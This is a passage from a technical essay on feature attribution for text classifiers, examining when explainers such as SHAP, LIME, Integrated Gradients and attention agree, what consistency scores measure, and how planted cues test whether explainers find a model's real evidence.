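Sarpong and Commey also argue that disagreement is mathematically unavoidable, citing Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. But that paper proves something else. It asks whether a user who sees only a feature's score can tell how the model would respond if the feature changed slightly. The main theorem has four conditions:

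- The explainer is complete, so its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
- The explainer is linear in a particular sense: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function and its own part of the baseline.
- The feature varies continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about.
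- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet the first two conditions, and neural networks of moderate size usually meet the last. The user then tests a hypothesis, for example that the output rises as the feature rises, against the alternative that it falls. Specificity is the probability of accepting the hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true, both for the least favourable model. For any test that uses only the scores,

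$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves equality, with 0.5 for each, so no such test has a better guarantee than guessing.

Two models that each take one feature, x, illustrate the proof. The baseline value of x is 0 and its actual value is 1. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises linearly from 0 to 1.1 as x goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so any complete explainer gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising x slightly above 1 increases A's output and decreases B's, and the user can't tell from the score which model they have.

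This argument does not require explainers to disagree. In the models that Bilodeau and colleagues construct for the proof, all complete and linear explainers that share a baseline give the feature in question the same score. Integrated Gradients and SHAP could therefore give a feature the same score while the user learns nothing about how changing it would affect the prediction.

The theorem describes the worst case, but some evidence suggests that the problem is common. For certain baselines and models of the form ax^n − x, where a is drawn at random from a bell curve, the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables and images. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing when used to decide whether to raise or lower a feature and to detect whether the model was sensitive to it. Gradients,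 SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

The result has limited force for rationales. The proof assumes continuous inputs, and the researchers expect it to extend to discrete inputs only if they take more than a few values, whereas a word that is either present or absent has two. Embeddings are continuous, but a small change to one usually doesn't correspond to any real edit of the text. Someone who wants to know what happens without "bad" can also delete it and run the classifier again, which is close to the paper's advice to query the model directly.

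*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A user can learn nothing definite about a model from an explanation of one decision unless they can also assume that the model is simple, or that the explanation holds for nearby inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, which means that they rise and fall together. The proof relies on equally good models that rank the same features differently, so it is more relevant to agreement between models than to agreement between explainers applied to one model.

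### When does a disagreement say something about the model?

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two explainers is informative about the model only to the extent that they share a value function, a baseline, a path (the route from baseline to input along which a method such as Integrated Gradients adds up gradients) and a perturbation distribution (the rule for generating altered inputs). Otherwise, the disagreement reflects differences in those choices. Saliency and KernelSHAP, for example, calculate such different quantities that "it would be strange if they agreed".

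They propose a procedure for anyone who finds two explainers in conflict:

1. Check that both explain the same output and score the same units, such as whole words.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it again with many more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps have not explained the difference.

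The third step would help with Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, the two Shapley approximations that agreed poorly on DistilBERT. A near-exact Shapley calculation on a few short sentences could show which is less accurate. However, the procedure is less strict than the principle behind it, because it includes no explicit check that the two explainers use the same path and perturbation distribution. If these also matched, the explainers would have little reason to disagree apart from errors and software differences.

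The principle is also too strong because disagreement under different choices can reflect the model as well as the choices. With a blank as the baseline, removal and Shapley values differ by 0.5 on "not" and on "bad" but agree on "fun". The two methods would give identical scores if the invented model simply added up a number for each word. The gap therefore proves that "not" and "bad" each interact with at least one other word, even though the methods are designed to measure different things. An analyst who knows exactly what each explainer calculates can learn about the model from such a disagreement, but someone comparing two sets of highlights from unfamiliar software probably can't.

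A conflict between explainers can matter to the user even when it comes entirely from different design choices. Suppose a writer wants to know which word to delete so that "not bad, fun" loses its positive label. A tool that uses Shapley values of the score highlights "fun", but deleting "fun" leaves the score at 1.0 and the label positive. Another tool highlights "not", and deleting that word lowers the score to 0.6 and changes the label. The procedure would correctly attribute the conflict to the tools' value functions and outputs, but the writer would still need to know that only the second tool highlighted a word whose deletion changes the label.

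## Do different models rely on the same words?

Suppose two classifiers both label "The plot drags but the acting is superb" positive, and LIME marks "superb" as the main reason for the first and "but" as the main reason for the second. The second classifier may really depend on "but". Or the two classifiers may work in much the same way, and LIME gave a different result because it drew different randomly altered copies of the text. The two rationales alone don't show which explanation is right.

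For one sentence, a few extra runs can usually show whether a difference in rationales comes from the explainer or the classifiers. If LIME's rationale for the first classifier changes as much from run to run as it does between classifiers, the explainer is unstable. If the rationale is steady, the next test is to delete "but" and run both classifiers again. If the second classifier's score fell from 0.90 to 0.55 and the first's only from 0.92 to 0.90, that would show that only the second depends much on that word. Large studies rarely run these checks on each text. They rely instead on a general rule about when two models should get similar explanations, and researchers disagree about the rule.

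### When two models should get the same explanation

Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec define consistency by comparing the explanations of models that make the same prediction. An explainer would do badly on the example, since both classifiers chose "positive" but the rationales differ. Doing badly is only a fault if models that predict the same thing must also reason in the same way, the assumption Jacovi and Goldberg found behind some tests of faithfulness. Atanasova and colleagues object that similar predictions can come from different reasoning. That must happen quite often when there are two labels and eight words to base them on.

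Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a stricter condition, called implementation invariance. Two networks should get the same attribution scores if they give the same output for every possible input, even if they work differently inside. This is easier to defend because deleting or replacing any word would have the same effect on both networks. But separately trained classifiers almost never give the same output for every input. Even the "superb"-only classifier and the one that accepts either "superb" or "brilliant" give different outputs when "superb" is deleted from a text containing both words.

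### The rationale consistency score

Atanasova and colleagues replaced "same prediction" with "similar internal activity". A network's activations are the numbers its neurons produce while it processes a text, and the researchers argue that these reveal more of the reasoning than the final label does. Their rationale consistency score tests whether an explainer gives more similar explanations where two models have more similar activations:

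1. Train several copies of one architecture from different random seeds, and make further copies with random weights and no training. The untrained copies ensure that some pairs of models differ greatly.
2. Run two copies, M_s and M_p, on a text x_i and calculate the distance between their activations, averaged over layers and neurons.
3. Apply the same explainer ω to both copies and calculate the distance between the two sets of attribution scores.
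4. Repeat this for every text and calculate Spearman's correlation between the two lists of distances.

In symbols, with D for distance:

$$\rho = \text{Spearman}_{i}\Big(D\big(M_s(x_i), M_p(x_i)\big),\; D\big(\omega^{M_s}_{x_i}, \omega^{M_p}_{x_i}\big)\Big)$$

Here is an invented example with five texts:

| Text | Activation distance | Explanation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
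| 3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The texts rank in the same order in both columns, except that texts 3 and 4 swap places. The squared differences in rank sum to 2, so the score is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.90.

The score depends on the order of the explanation distances, not their size, so a score of 0.90 doesn't mean that the two models' rationales overlap. If every explanation distance were ten times as large, the score would still be 0.90. An explainer that returned the same rationale for every model would have perfect cross-model agreement but no score, because every explanation distance would be zero and the correlation would be undefined.

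The attribution scores in step 3 are for the text's correct label, not the label the model chose. On misclassified texts, the test therefore compares explanations of a class that at least one of the models rejected. This probably matters most for the LSTM on film reviews, where its average F1 score was only 0.57.

### Are consistent explainers also faithful?

Atanasova and colleagues suggested that low scores would help identify unfaithful explainers. They tested nine explainers on sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets, using BERT, an LSTM and a CNN (a network that detects short patterns of words). Three of the explainers were LIME, occlusion and Shapley values from sampled word orders. The other six were average and L2 norm versions of saliency, input times gradient, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network.

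The team measured faithfulness on the same models with a deletion curve, masking the highest-scoring words in steps of 10%, from 0% to 100%. In the caption above the results, a low value is good, because performance falls early if the explainer ranked the important words first. But a high value would be good under the paper's formula, which adds up the loss in performance instead of what remains. The caption must be right, because the team calls the gradient methods the most faithful and they have the lowest values.

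These are the results for the CNN on tweets:

| Explainer | Consistency (high is good) | Faithfulness measure (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.730 | 65.78 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.704 | 64.72 |
| Saliency, L2 norm | 0.499 | 35.67 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 norm | 0.498 | 35.60 |
| Input times gradient, L2 norm | 0.495 | 35.86 |
| Occlusion | 0.372 | 61.17 |
| Saliency, average | 0.320 | 35.70 |
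| Guided backpropagation, average | 0.173 | 44.93 |
| Input times gradient, average | 0.002 | 64.45 |
| Random scores | −0.002 | 56.45 |

LIME had the best consistency and the worst faithfulness of all, worse even than random scores. Saliency with averaged values was among the most faithful explainers despite a consistency of only 0.320. (The random baseline for faithfulness is a little uncertain, because the paper gives one figure per dataset and not one for each network.)

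The tweets are an extreme case. The next table shows rank correlations, calculated from the published results, between consistency and faithfulness across the nine explainers. A positive figure means that the more consistent explainers also tended to be more faithful.

| Network | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| CNN | 0.43 | 0.72 | −0.17 |
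| LSTM | −0.15 | −0.28 | 0.67 |

The consistency score would have been a reasonable guide to faithfulness for BERT, but would have been misleading for the LSTM on two of the three datasets. The correlations are imprecise because each is calculated from only nine explainers, and the three L2-norm methods often behave almost identically. They still show that the score can't replace a faithfulness test on a new model.

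The paper's summary also overstates occlusion's consistency for the LSTM. It describes occlusion as the most consistent explainer on every task, but occlusion leads only on film reviews. LIME is slightly ahead on sentence pairs (0.700 against 0.697), and averaged saliency is well ahead on tweets (0.667 against 0.454).

### A high score for random numbers

Random attribution scores contain no information about any model, so their consistency should be about zero. It was between −0.035 and 0.010 in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset, but 0.426 for the CNN on film reviews. LIME's 0.584 on the same reviews is therefore much less impressive than it looks, and two of the averaged gradient methods were less consistent than the random scores.

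Atanasova and colleagues don't explain the figure, so any account of it is conjecture. Text length may be the cause. The reviews average 835 tokens, and if the program summed the differences over all words, a longer review would produce a larger distance between any two lists of random scores. If the distance between activations also grew with length, the two distances would rise together. This explanation would fit the near-zero results for the other two networks on the same reviews. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, which would make many of the reviews equally long, and for the LSTM the team used only the output activations, whose number doesn't depend on text length. But sentence pairs and tweets vary in length too, and the CNN's random scores had a consistency of almost exactly zero on both.

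Scaling is another possible cause. The team rescaled both kinds of distance to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling a complete list keeps its order, so it can't affect Spearman's correlation. But the correlation could change if the team rescaled each batch of texts, or each pair of models, separately and then combined the results. One very long review might then push the other values in its group towards zero on both measures, which would create a correlation between them.

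The researchers must have combined results from several pairs of models, because the p-value beside the 0.426 implies about 2,400 comparisons and there were only 199 test reviews. Combining pairs can produce a good score by itself. Suppose two trained copies have activation distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three texts and explanation distances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A trained and an untrained copy have activation distances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and explanation distances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The rank correlation is −1 within each pair of models but 0.54 across all six comparisons. An explainer could therefore get that score just by treating trained and untrained models differently. It might only give larger attribution scores for one than for the other, since the distance depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

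### Does activation distance measure reasoning?

Even a perfect calculation would depend on the assumption that models with similar activations reason alike. Suppose a small network has two neurons with activations 0.8 and 0.2 for some text. A second network has the same two neurons in the opposite order, with their connections swapped to match, so its activations are 0.2 and 0.8. The two networks compute the same thing, but a neuron-by-neuron comparison gives an average distance of 0.6. Averaging each network's activations first gives 0.5 for both, and so a distance of 0. But a third network with activations 0.5 and 0.5 would also be at distance 0, even if its neurons computed something different.

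This is a practical problem for the CNN and the LSTM because, apart from their word embeddings, they start training from random weights. The tenth neuron in one copy need not have the same function as the tenth neuron in another. Copies of BERT start from the same pretrained weights, so their neurons probably correspond better. In any network, though, activations also reflect things that don't affect the label, so two classifiers could represent the topic of a film quite differently and still base their labels on the same word.

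Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, replaced activations with attention weights averaged over the layers, but otherwise kept the procedure much the same. They tested six explainers on five transformers, with film reviews and tweets. The attention-based explainer scored 0.9999 in all ten cases. This result seems circular, because comparing attention with attention should give a score close to that. The same explainer agreed poorly with human rankings of the words, scoring between 0.06 and 0.21 and coming last or second-last of the six in nine of the ten cases. Mersha and colleagues conclude that it gives identical explanations across all texts and models, but a correlation between distances can't show that.

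Their other results suggest that the score depends heavily on the choice of internal measure. LIME scored 0.974 for BERT on film reviews, compared with 0.269 in Atanasova and colleagues' study, which used a different collection of reviews. Grad-CAM, a gradient method developed for images, scored between −0.83 and −0.97. Taken literally, these scores mean that the more two models' attention differed on a text, the more alike their explanations were. Such a consistent reversal looks more like an artifact of the calculation than a defect in the explainer.

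### Copies that differ only in their random seed

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, compared rationales directly, without internal measurements. They trained pairs of classifiers with the same architecture, data and training schedule but different starting weights, using four transformers and four datasets: financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews, and biographies sorted by profession. The two classifiers in a pair gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the texts. For those texts, the researchers measured the Jaccard overlap between the two classifiers' top 25% of tokens, which would be about 0.14 if the tokens were selected at random.

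The starting weights differed only in the last part of the network, the classification head, which turns the encoder's output into a label. The pretrained encoder was the same in both classifiers, and training changed at most its last two layers. As a second comparison, the team paired each trained classifier with one whose head had random weights and no training. The average overlaps over all 16 combinations were:

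| Explainer | Two trained classifiers | Trained classifier and one with an untrained head |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Saliency's rationales for two classifiers were as similar when one had an untrained head as when both were trained. Its agreement of 0.68 therefore can't be evidence that the two trained classifiers had learned to rely on the same words. The agreement presumably comes from the encoder they share. KernelSHAP's overlap dropped by more than half when the second head was untrained, so a good part of its 0.65 does depend on training. KernelSHAP was also the most faithful of the four, measured by the share of tokens the team had to remove before the label changed. For BERT on single review sentences, that share was 22% for KernelSHAP, 50% for saliency and 61% for removal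 in random order.

Agreement varies widely between texts, which averages don't show. Both copies predicted positive for a sentence that begins "at heart the movie is a deftly wrought suspense yarn", but their six top tokens according to saliency had only "at" and "yarn" in common. For a sentence about an "infectious cultural fable", all five top tokens matched.

Matching labels on ordinary test texts don't establish that two classifiers are functionally equivalent, because implementation invariance concerns every possible input, including texts with words missing. Zafar and colleagues checked only those labels before calling their classifiers almost functionally equivalent, so they go too far in treating the incomplete overlap as a failure of the explainers. They suggest that it arises because a favourable review often contains several words of praise, any of which would be enough for the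 label. One copy may therefore come to depend on "superb" and another on "brilliant", and if so, the explainers are right to mark different words. Sampling noise can't explain why saliency differs between copies, because saliency involves no random sampling. KernelSHAP does sample randomly, and without repeated runs on one classifier it is unclear how much of its disagreement is noise.

*More Than Words*, by the same group, found somewhat better agreement on whole sentences than on single words. With SHAP and BERT, the top quarter of sentences was identical for two starting points in 53% of film reviews. Sentences had the higher median overlap in 8 of 12 combinations, but words had the higher overlap on a dataset of Wikipedia text. Exact matches are also more likely by chance with sentences. In a review of eight sentences, two random choices of the top two would match once in 28 times, whereas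 two random choices of fifty words out of two hundred would almost never match.

Two copies per model are too few to show the range of rationales that training can produce. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) trained 200 copies of CamemBERT, a French BERT-style model, to tell news articles from opinion pieces. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. This method is deterministic, so it adds no sampling noise.

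The researchers correlated the scores from different copies on two short news texts and found correlations of 0.15 and 0.39. Keeping only the 50 most accurate copies gave 0.18 and 0.47, but the confidence intervals overlapped the original ones, so choosing more accurate models didn't clearly make the explanations more similar. On another news text, two copies mainly highlighted punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while a third highlighted the political actors, such as "parties" and "government".

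For comparison, Bogaert and colleagues trained a logistic regression on nineteen linguistic features, such as the share of adjectives and negations. Training always reaches the same solution, so the explanation is always the same. The model classified only 88.9% of articles correctly.

*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) reports that agreement between copies trained with different seeds was generally low for speech classifiers too, although the copies gave the same label to the vast majority of recordings.

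### Why some tasks give more agreement than others

The clearest evidence on what raises or lowers agreement between copies comes from Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. They wrote 10,000 ten-word sentences in two classes that differed only in a name, "John" in one class and "James" in the other. They trained 200 copies of RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, and explained 100 of them with layer-wise relevance propagation. All of these copies classified the test sentences perfectly. Their explanations were nearly identical, and only the name got a high score.

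Shuffling the words in each sentence lowered agreement slightly. Removing the marker from one class lowered it more. When the researchers replaced "James" with a random word, only the absence of "John" distinguished the second class. The copies still made no mistakes, but agreement on that class fell to about 0.7. An explainer that scores the words in a text cannot mark the absence of a name.

That 0.7 isn't directly comparable with Bogaert and colleagues' figures, because Loncour and colleagues correlated each copy's scores with the average scores of all the other copies, and averaging removes much of the noise. If the copies share a common pattern and differ only by independent noise, the correlation with the average is roughly the square root of the correlation between two single copies. A value of 0.7 would then correspond to about 0.5 between two copies, and Bogaert and colleagues' 0.15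 and 0.39 would become about 0.39 and 0.63 if measured against the average.

Even 0.5 is surprisingly high agreement for texts in which no word marks the class. The highest average scores seemed to fall on words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. The words near the replacement may have been real evidence, since "today" in place of a name makes an odd sentence. The words at the two ends probably scored high because of their position. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) studies such preferences for particular words and positions across ten copies of a model trained from different seeds. It argues that at least some of these preferences come from the explainers, because different explainers show different preferences for the same copy. An explainer that tends to score the first word of a sentence highly will do so for every model, and this alone will raise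 agreement between models.

Loncour and colleagues then compared two real tasks: telling astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts, and the French task of telling news from opinion. The copies agreed significantly more on the abstracts. The researchers suggest this is because the abstracts contain words distinctive to their field, whereas opinion writing has few words of its own. A word such as "galaxy" or "prime" would nearly be enough to classify an abstract. Accuracy was also higher on the abstracts (99.8%) than on the articles (about 96%), which fits this explanation. But the tasks also differed in language, model and text length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of vocabulary.

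### Models with different architectures

Atanasova and colleagues left out comparisons between architectures because they expected different architectures to have different rationales. Direct measurements on text are scarce. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons among tree-based, linear and neural models across 24 datasets. One of its main examples is COMPAS, a tabular dataset on criminal defendants. Except for neural networks, models of the same type trained on the same split had feature rankings with a correlation of 1.000. For neural networks the correlation was 0.552 in the larger study, but they still agreed more with one another than with models of another type.

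The paper attributes the gap to interactions between features rather than chance in training. A linear model gives each feature one weight, so it can only represent "not bad" as the sum of "not" and "bad", while a tree can make the effect of one word depend on the other. Two models of different types can therefore be equally accurate and still have to assign different importance to the same words.

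A more favourable reading is that different architectures use different parts of the same evidence. The paper objects that disagreement would then be spread evenly over all the cases, and it isn't. This objection seems too quick, at least for text, because models can only use different evidence where a text contains several words that are each enough to support the classification. Disagreement should therefore cluster in those texts even on the favourable reading.

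### When models learn the same shortcut

Models trained on the same data can all learn the same accidental pattern, so high agreement between them is weak evidence that the words they highlight are relevant to the class. In the newsgroup messages that Ribeiro and colleagues used, "Posting" occurred almost only in the atheism class. Any classifier that learns from these messages gains accuracy by relying on "Posting", whatever its seed and probably whatever its architecture. If a hundred such classifiers all highlighted the word, they would provide almost no more evidence than one that it has anything to do with atheism.

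The names "John" and "James" are an extreme example of this. All the copies agreed that the name decided the label, and they were right, because it was the only usable difference between the classes. Their agreement was a sign that they really relied on the word, but it gave no reason to think that the word would still identify the class in sentences from other sources.

Models also share pretraining. Zafar and colleagues' classifiers took nearly all of their encoder from pretraining, and saliency gave similar rationales even when one classifier had learned nothing about the task. Copies of one pretrained model may therefore agree because of what they learned in pretraining.

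Training another classifier on data from a different source, such as messages without headers, can help reveal a shared shortcut. If the rationale stays the same, it is less likely to result from a coincidental pattern in one dataset, though the new data could contain the same pattern. If the second classifier no longer highlights "Posting", at least one of the two was relying on something particular to its own data.

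Disagreement doesn't rule out a shared shortcut either. LIME's rationale for one newsgroup message also included "Host", another word from the message header. If the two words usually occur together, one copy may learn to depend on "Posting" and another on "Host". The copies would then share no top words, even though both classify messages by the header.

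## Does agreement show that the highlighted words are the real evidence?

Agreement between two explainers is good evidence that they found the right words only if they tend to make different mistakes. Explainers that share a method or a baseline can make the same mistake, so they may agree even when they are wrong. Researchers have nonetheless often judged new explainers by how well they agree with established ones, a practice that goes back to an argument about attention weights.

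### The dispute over attention

By 2019, many researchers were displaying attention weights as heatmaps and treating them as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights are to explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

To test the first condition, Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTM classifiers with attention and calculated Kendall's tau between the attention weights and scores from gradients and occlusion. On single sentences from film reviews, tau averaged about 0.39 with gradients and 0.34 with occlusion. On newsgroup messages about hockey and baseball, both averages were only about 0.1. Gradients and occlusion agreed considerably better with each other than with attention on every dataset except SNLI. Attention agreed much more closely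 with gradients in a simpler network that processes each word separately before weighting it. Tau was between 0.65 and 0.81 on the seven datasets of single texts. Jain and Wallace suspect that attention agrees less with gradients in the BiLSTM because it mixes neighbouring words.

"Attention is not Explanation" also tested whether changing the attention weights, while leaving the rest of the network alone, would change the prediction. In one negative film review, the network's own weights highlighted "waste". A very different set of weights highlighted "was" and gave the same output, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. The paper argues that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so the highlights are misleading.

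Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing and objected only to the second test. A network learns to calculate its attention weights together with everything else, but Jain and Wallace set the new weights by hand for each text and did not show that any trained network would produce them. Alternative weights are also easy to find, because a film review has 179 tokens on average, and that many weights can combine into the same single score in many ways. Researchers also offer attention as one explanation among several, so finding a second explanation doesn't refute the first.

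Wiegreffe and Pinter also forced some classifiers to give every word the same attention weight. On the newsgroup messages, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped this dataset because a classifier that barely needs attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations on this same dataset, where the weights hardly mattered.

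In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter passed the BiLSTM's attention weights to a second network that saw each word in isolation. On hospital notes, where the task was to detect diabetes, the second network had an F1 score of 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. The BiLSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. They could still be unfaithful, because a word that helps the second network may not have driven the BiLSTM's prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete networks that made nearly the same predictions with very different attention, and they concede that this should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation of a decision.

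Both sides therefore accepted correlation with gradients and occlusion as a fair test, although Jain and Wallace warned that they did not regard either measure as ground truth. Serrano and Smith (2019) used a test that needs no second explainer. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), they modified the attention weights and found that the weights often did not identify the parts of the text's representation that mattered most to the prediction.

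Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether attention-based explanations increased people's trust in a model and their reliance on it. They considered only tasks where attention correlates well with feature importance, and concluded from their experiments that attention can't serve as an explanation. Trust is different from faithfulness, so the result doesn't show that the highlighted words were wrong. It does suggest that an explanation can correlate well with feature importance and still be of little use to people.

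### Objections to agreement as a test

Neely and colleagues report that several later papers treated a higher correlation with an established explainer as a sign of more faithful attention, a practice they call "agreement as evaluation". Mohankumar and colleagues, for example, altered a BiLSTM so that its attention weights correlated better with Integrated Gradients.

One objection is that established explainers don't agree with one another, at least on DistilBERT, so it makes little sense to expect attention to agree with them. This has less force against the original experiment, because gradients and occlusion agreed fairly well on the BiLSTM and attention was the exception. On DistilBERT the problem is arguably worse than Neely and colleagues suggest. If the scores of two established explainers have a correlation of ρ, a new explainer can reach the same correlation with both of them, up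 to

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

If two established explainers have a correlation of ρ = 0.05, a new explainer's average correlation with them can be at most 0.72. A developer can reach that maximum by putting the two explainers' scores on the same scale and averaging them. Suppose one of the two is perfectly faithful and the other is nearly random. An exact copy of the faithful one would have correlations of 1 and 0.05 with them, an average of 0.53. The blend would average 0.72 and look better, even though half of it comes from the nearly random explainer.

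Neely and colleagues also object that two explainers can highlight much the same words and still have weakly correlated rankings, as with the "technically" sentence. Tau can also be high when explainers give different main reasons for the label. For example, it is 0.99 if they rank 20 words identically except for swapping the top two. Jain and Wallace had foreseen that unimportant words might add noise to tau, but argued that this noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and occlusion, which was much higher. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, though they admit that attention might still agree with the other measures on the top few words. A better measure of agreement would largely answer Neely and colleagues' objection, but it wouldn't show that explainers that agree are right.

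The remaining objection is that a text may have no single ideal ranking of its words. Neely and colleagues give the example of two words that contradict each other in a pair of sentences, and ask which is more important. Several rankings could be faithful, so explainers that differ would look worse than they are. This objection is much weaker when "important" has a precise meaning. If the question is which single deletion lowers the probability most, there is a definite answer, apart from ties, and two explainers that both claim to give it should agree. The objection therefore counts against comparing explainers that measure different things, but those that measure the same thing can still be compared.

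As an alternative, Neely and colleagues suggest trying several explainers and asking people whether the results match their intuition for the task, but this would only test plausibility. For future work, they plan a more promising test, in which they would build artificial data with a single correct ranking for each text and check whether explainers recover it.

### When agreement counts as evidence

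A hypothetical example shows how strongly agreement between explainers can indicate that they found the right word. Suppose a text has ten words, and the true top word is the one whose deletion would lower the predicted class's probability most. Each of two explainers marks this word with probability 0.6 and otherwise marks one of the other nine at random.

Suppose two explainers each mark one word in a text. Each marks the right word with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks one of nine wrong words at random. If the explainers are independent, both are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both mark the same wrong word with probability 0.4 × 0.4 / 9 = 0.018. They therefore agree on about 38% of texts, and agreement raises the probability that they are right from 0.60 to 0.36/0.378 = 0.95.

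Now suppose the second explainer copies the first with probability c and is otherwise independent. For accuracy p and n words,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{cp + (1-c)p^2}{c + (1-c)\left[p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{n-1}\right]}$$

| How often the second explainer copies the first | Texts on which they agree | Probability of being right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 38% | 0.95 |
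| Half the time | 69% | 0.70 |
| Always | 100% | 0.60 |

As the second explainer copies more from the first, the two agree more often, but each agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The agreement rate alone can't show how much copying took place. A rate of about 69% could come from copying, but it could also come from two independent explainers that are each right 83% of the time. The independent pair would almost always be right when they agreed.

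Explainers often share parts. Saliency, Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP all use gradients, while LIME and KernelSHAP both depend on removing words. If the classifier treats the blank that replaces a removed word as a negative word, LIME and KernelSHAP will both give misleading scores for the same reason. Agreement among five gradient methods is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent methods.

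Even without copying, two explainers can have the same weakness. Suppose both tend to give emotional words high scores, and a film review uses the word "tragic" in a plot summary, where it has no effect on the label. Each explainer finds the true top word with probability 0.6 and marks "tragic" whenever it misses. Both are right with probability 0.36 and both mark "tragic" with probability 0.16, so when they agree they are right only 69% of the time, which is about as bad as copying half the time.

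On harder texts of this kind, agreement can even be evidence that the explainers are wrong. If each independently finds the true word with probability 0.3 and otherwise marks "tragic", they are right in 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49) = 16% of the cases where they agree. A reader who sees two matching rationales therefore has less reason to trust them than a reader who sees only one, which has a 30% chance of being right.

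The calculation requires each explainer's accuracy and the overlap in their errors, and researchers can't measure either from an ordinary dataset. They can learn more if they know in advance which word the classifier relies on.

### Planted cues

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted such words in three datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), whole film reviews (IMDb) and Wikipedia comments that may be toxic. They inserted made-up tokens into copies of real texts, labelled each copy according to its inserted tokens, and added the copies to the training data, enlarging it by 20%. In the simplest type of cue, a single token determined the label. In another, the token counted only if a second token was also present. In a third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

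The researchers then checked that the classifiers relied on the cues. BERT and LSTM classifiers trained with the cues were right on at least 99.7% of test texts that contained them. Classifiers trained without the cues were right on 50%, no better than guessing, so nothing else in those texts could have revealed the label.

For the single-token cue, precision is the share of texts in which an explainer gives the cue its highest score. These are the results for SST-2:

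| Explainer | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, masked or unknown words as baseline | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Bastings and colleagues did not measure agreement between explainers, but we can estimate its limits from their precision figures. On BERT, saliency misses the cue in about 1% of texts and LIME in about 2%, so both must mark the cue in at least 97% of texts and can agree on a wrong word in at most 1%. When these two agree, they are therefore right about 99% of the time. They also work quite differently, since saliency uses gradients and LIME deletes words.

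Results for input times gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give a reason not to rely on agreement. On BERT, the two methods had the same precision, to two decimal places, for all nine combinations of dataset and cue. Bastings and colleagues conclude that taking a thousand steps from the zero baseline makes no difference compared with taking one. If the two methods rank the words identically, as these results suggest, they agree on every SST-2 text and are wrong on 71% of them.

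The paper doesn't explain the match, but a likely reason is that BERT rescales its embeddings to a standard size before processing them. Shrinking every embedding by the same factor then has almost no effect on the output until the embeddings reach zero. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along this path, and each step would give the same ranking as input times gradient, so the two methods would be the same explainer on BERT.

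On the LSTM, both methods nearly always found the single-token cue. The same two explainers can therefore agree on the right words for one classifier and the wrong words for another. A developer without a planted cue would see only that the rationales match in both cases.

Explainers that find a single-token cue don't reliably find harder ones. When two tokens had to occur together in long film reviews, precision on the LSTM ranged from 0.27 to 0.71 across the configurations in the main results. For BERT on SST-2, when the order of two tokens determined the label, saliency still had a precision of 1.00, but LIME's fell to 0.77. The two methods would disagree on some of these texts, and saliency would usually be right.

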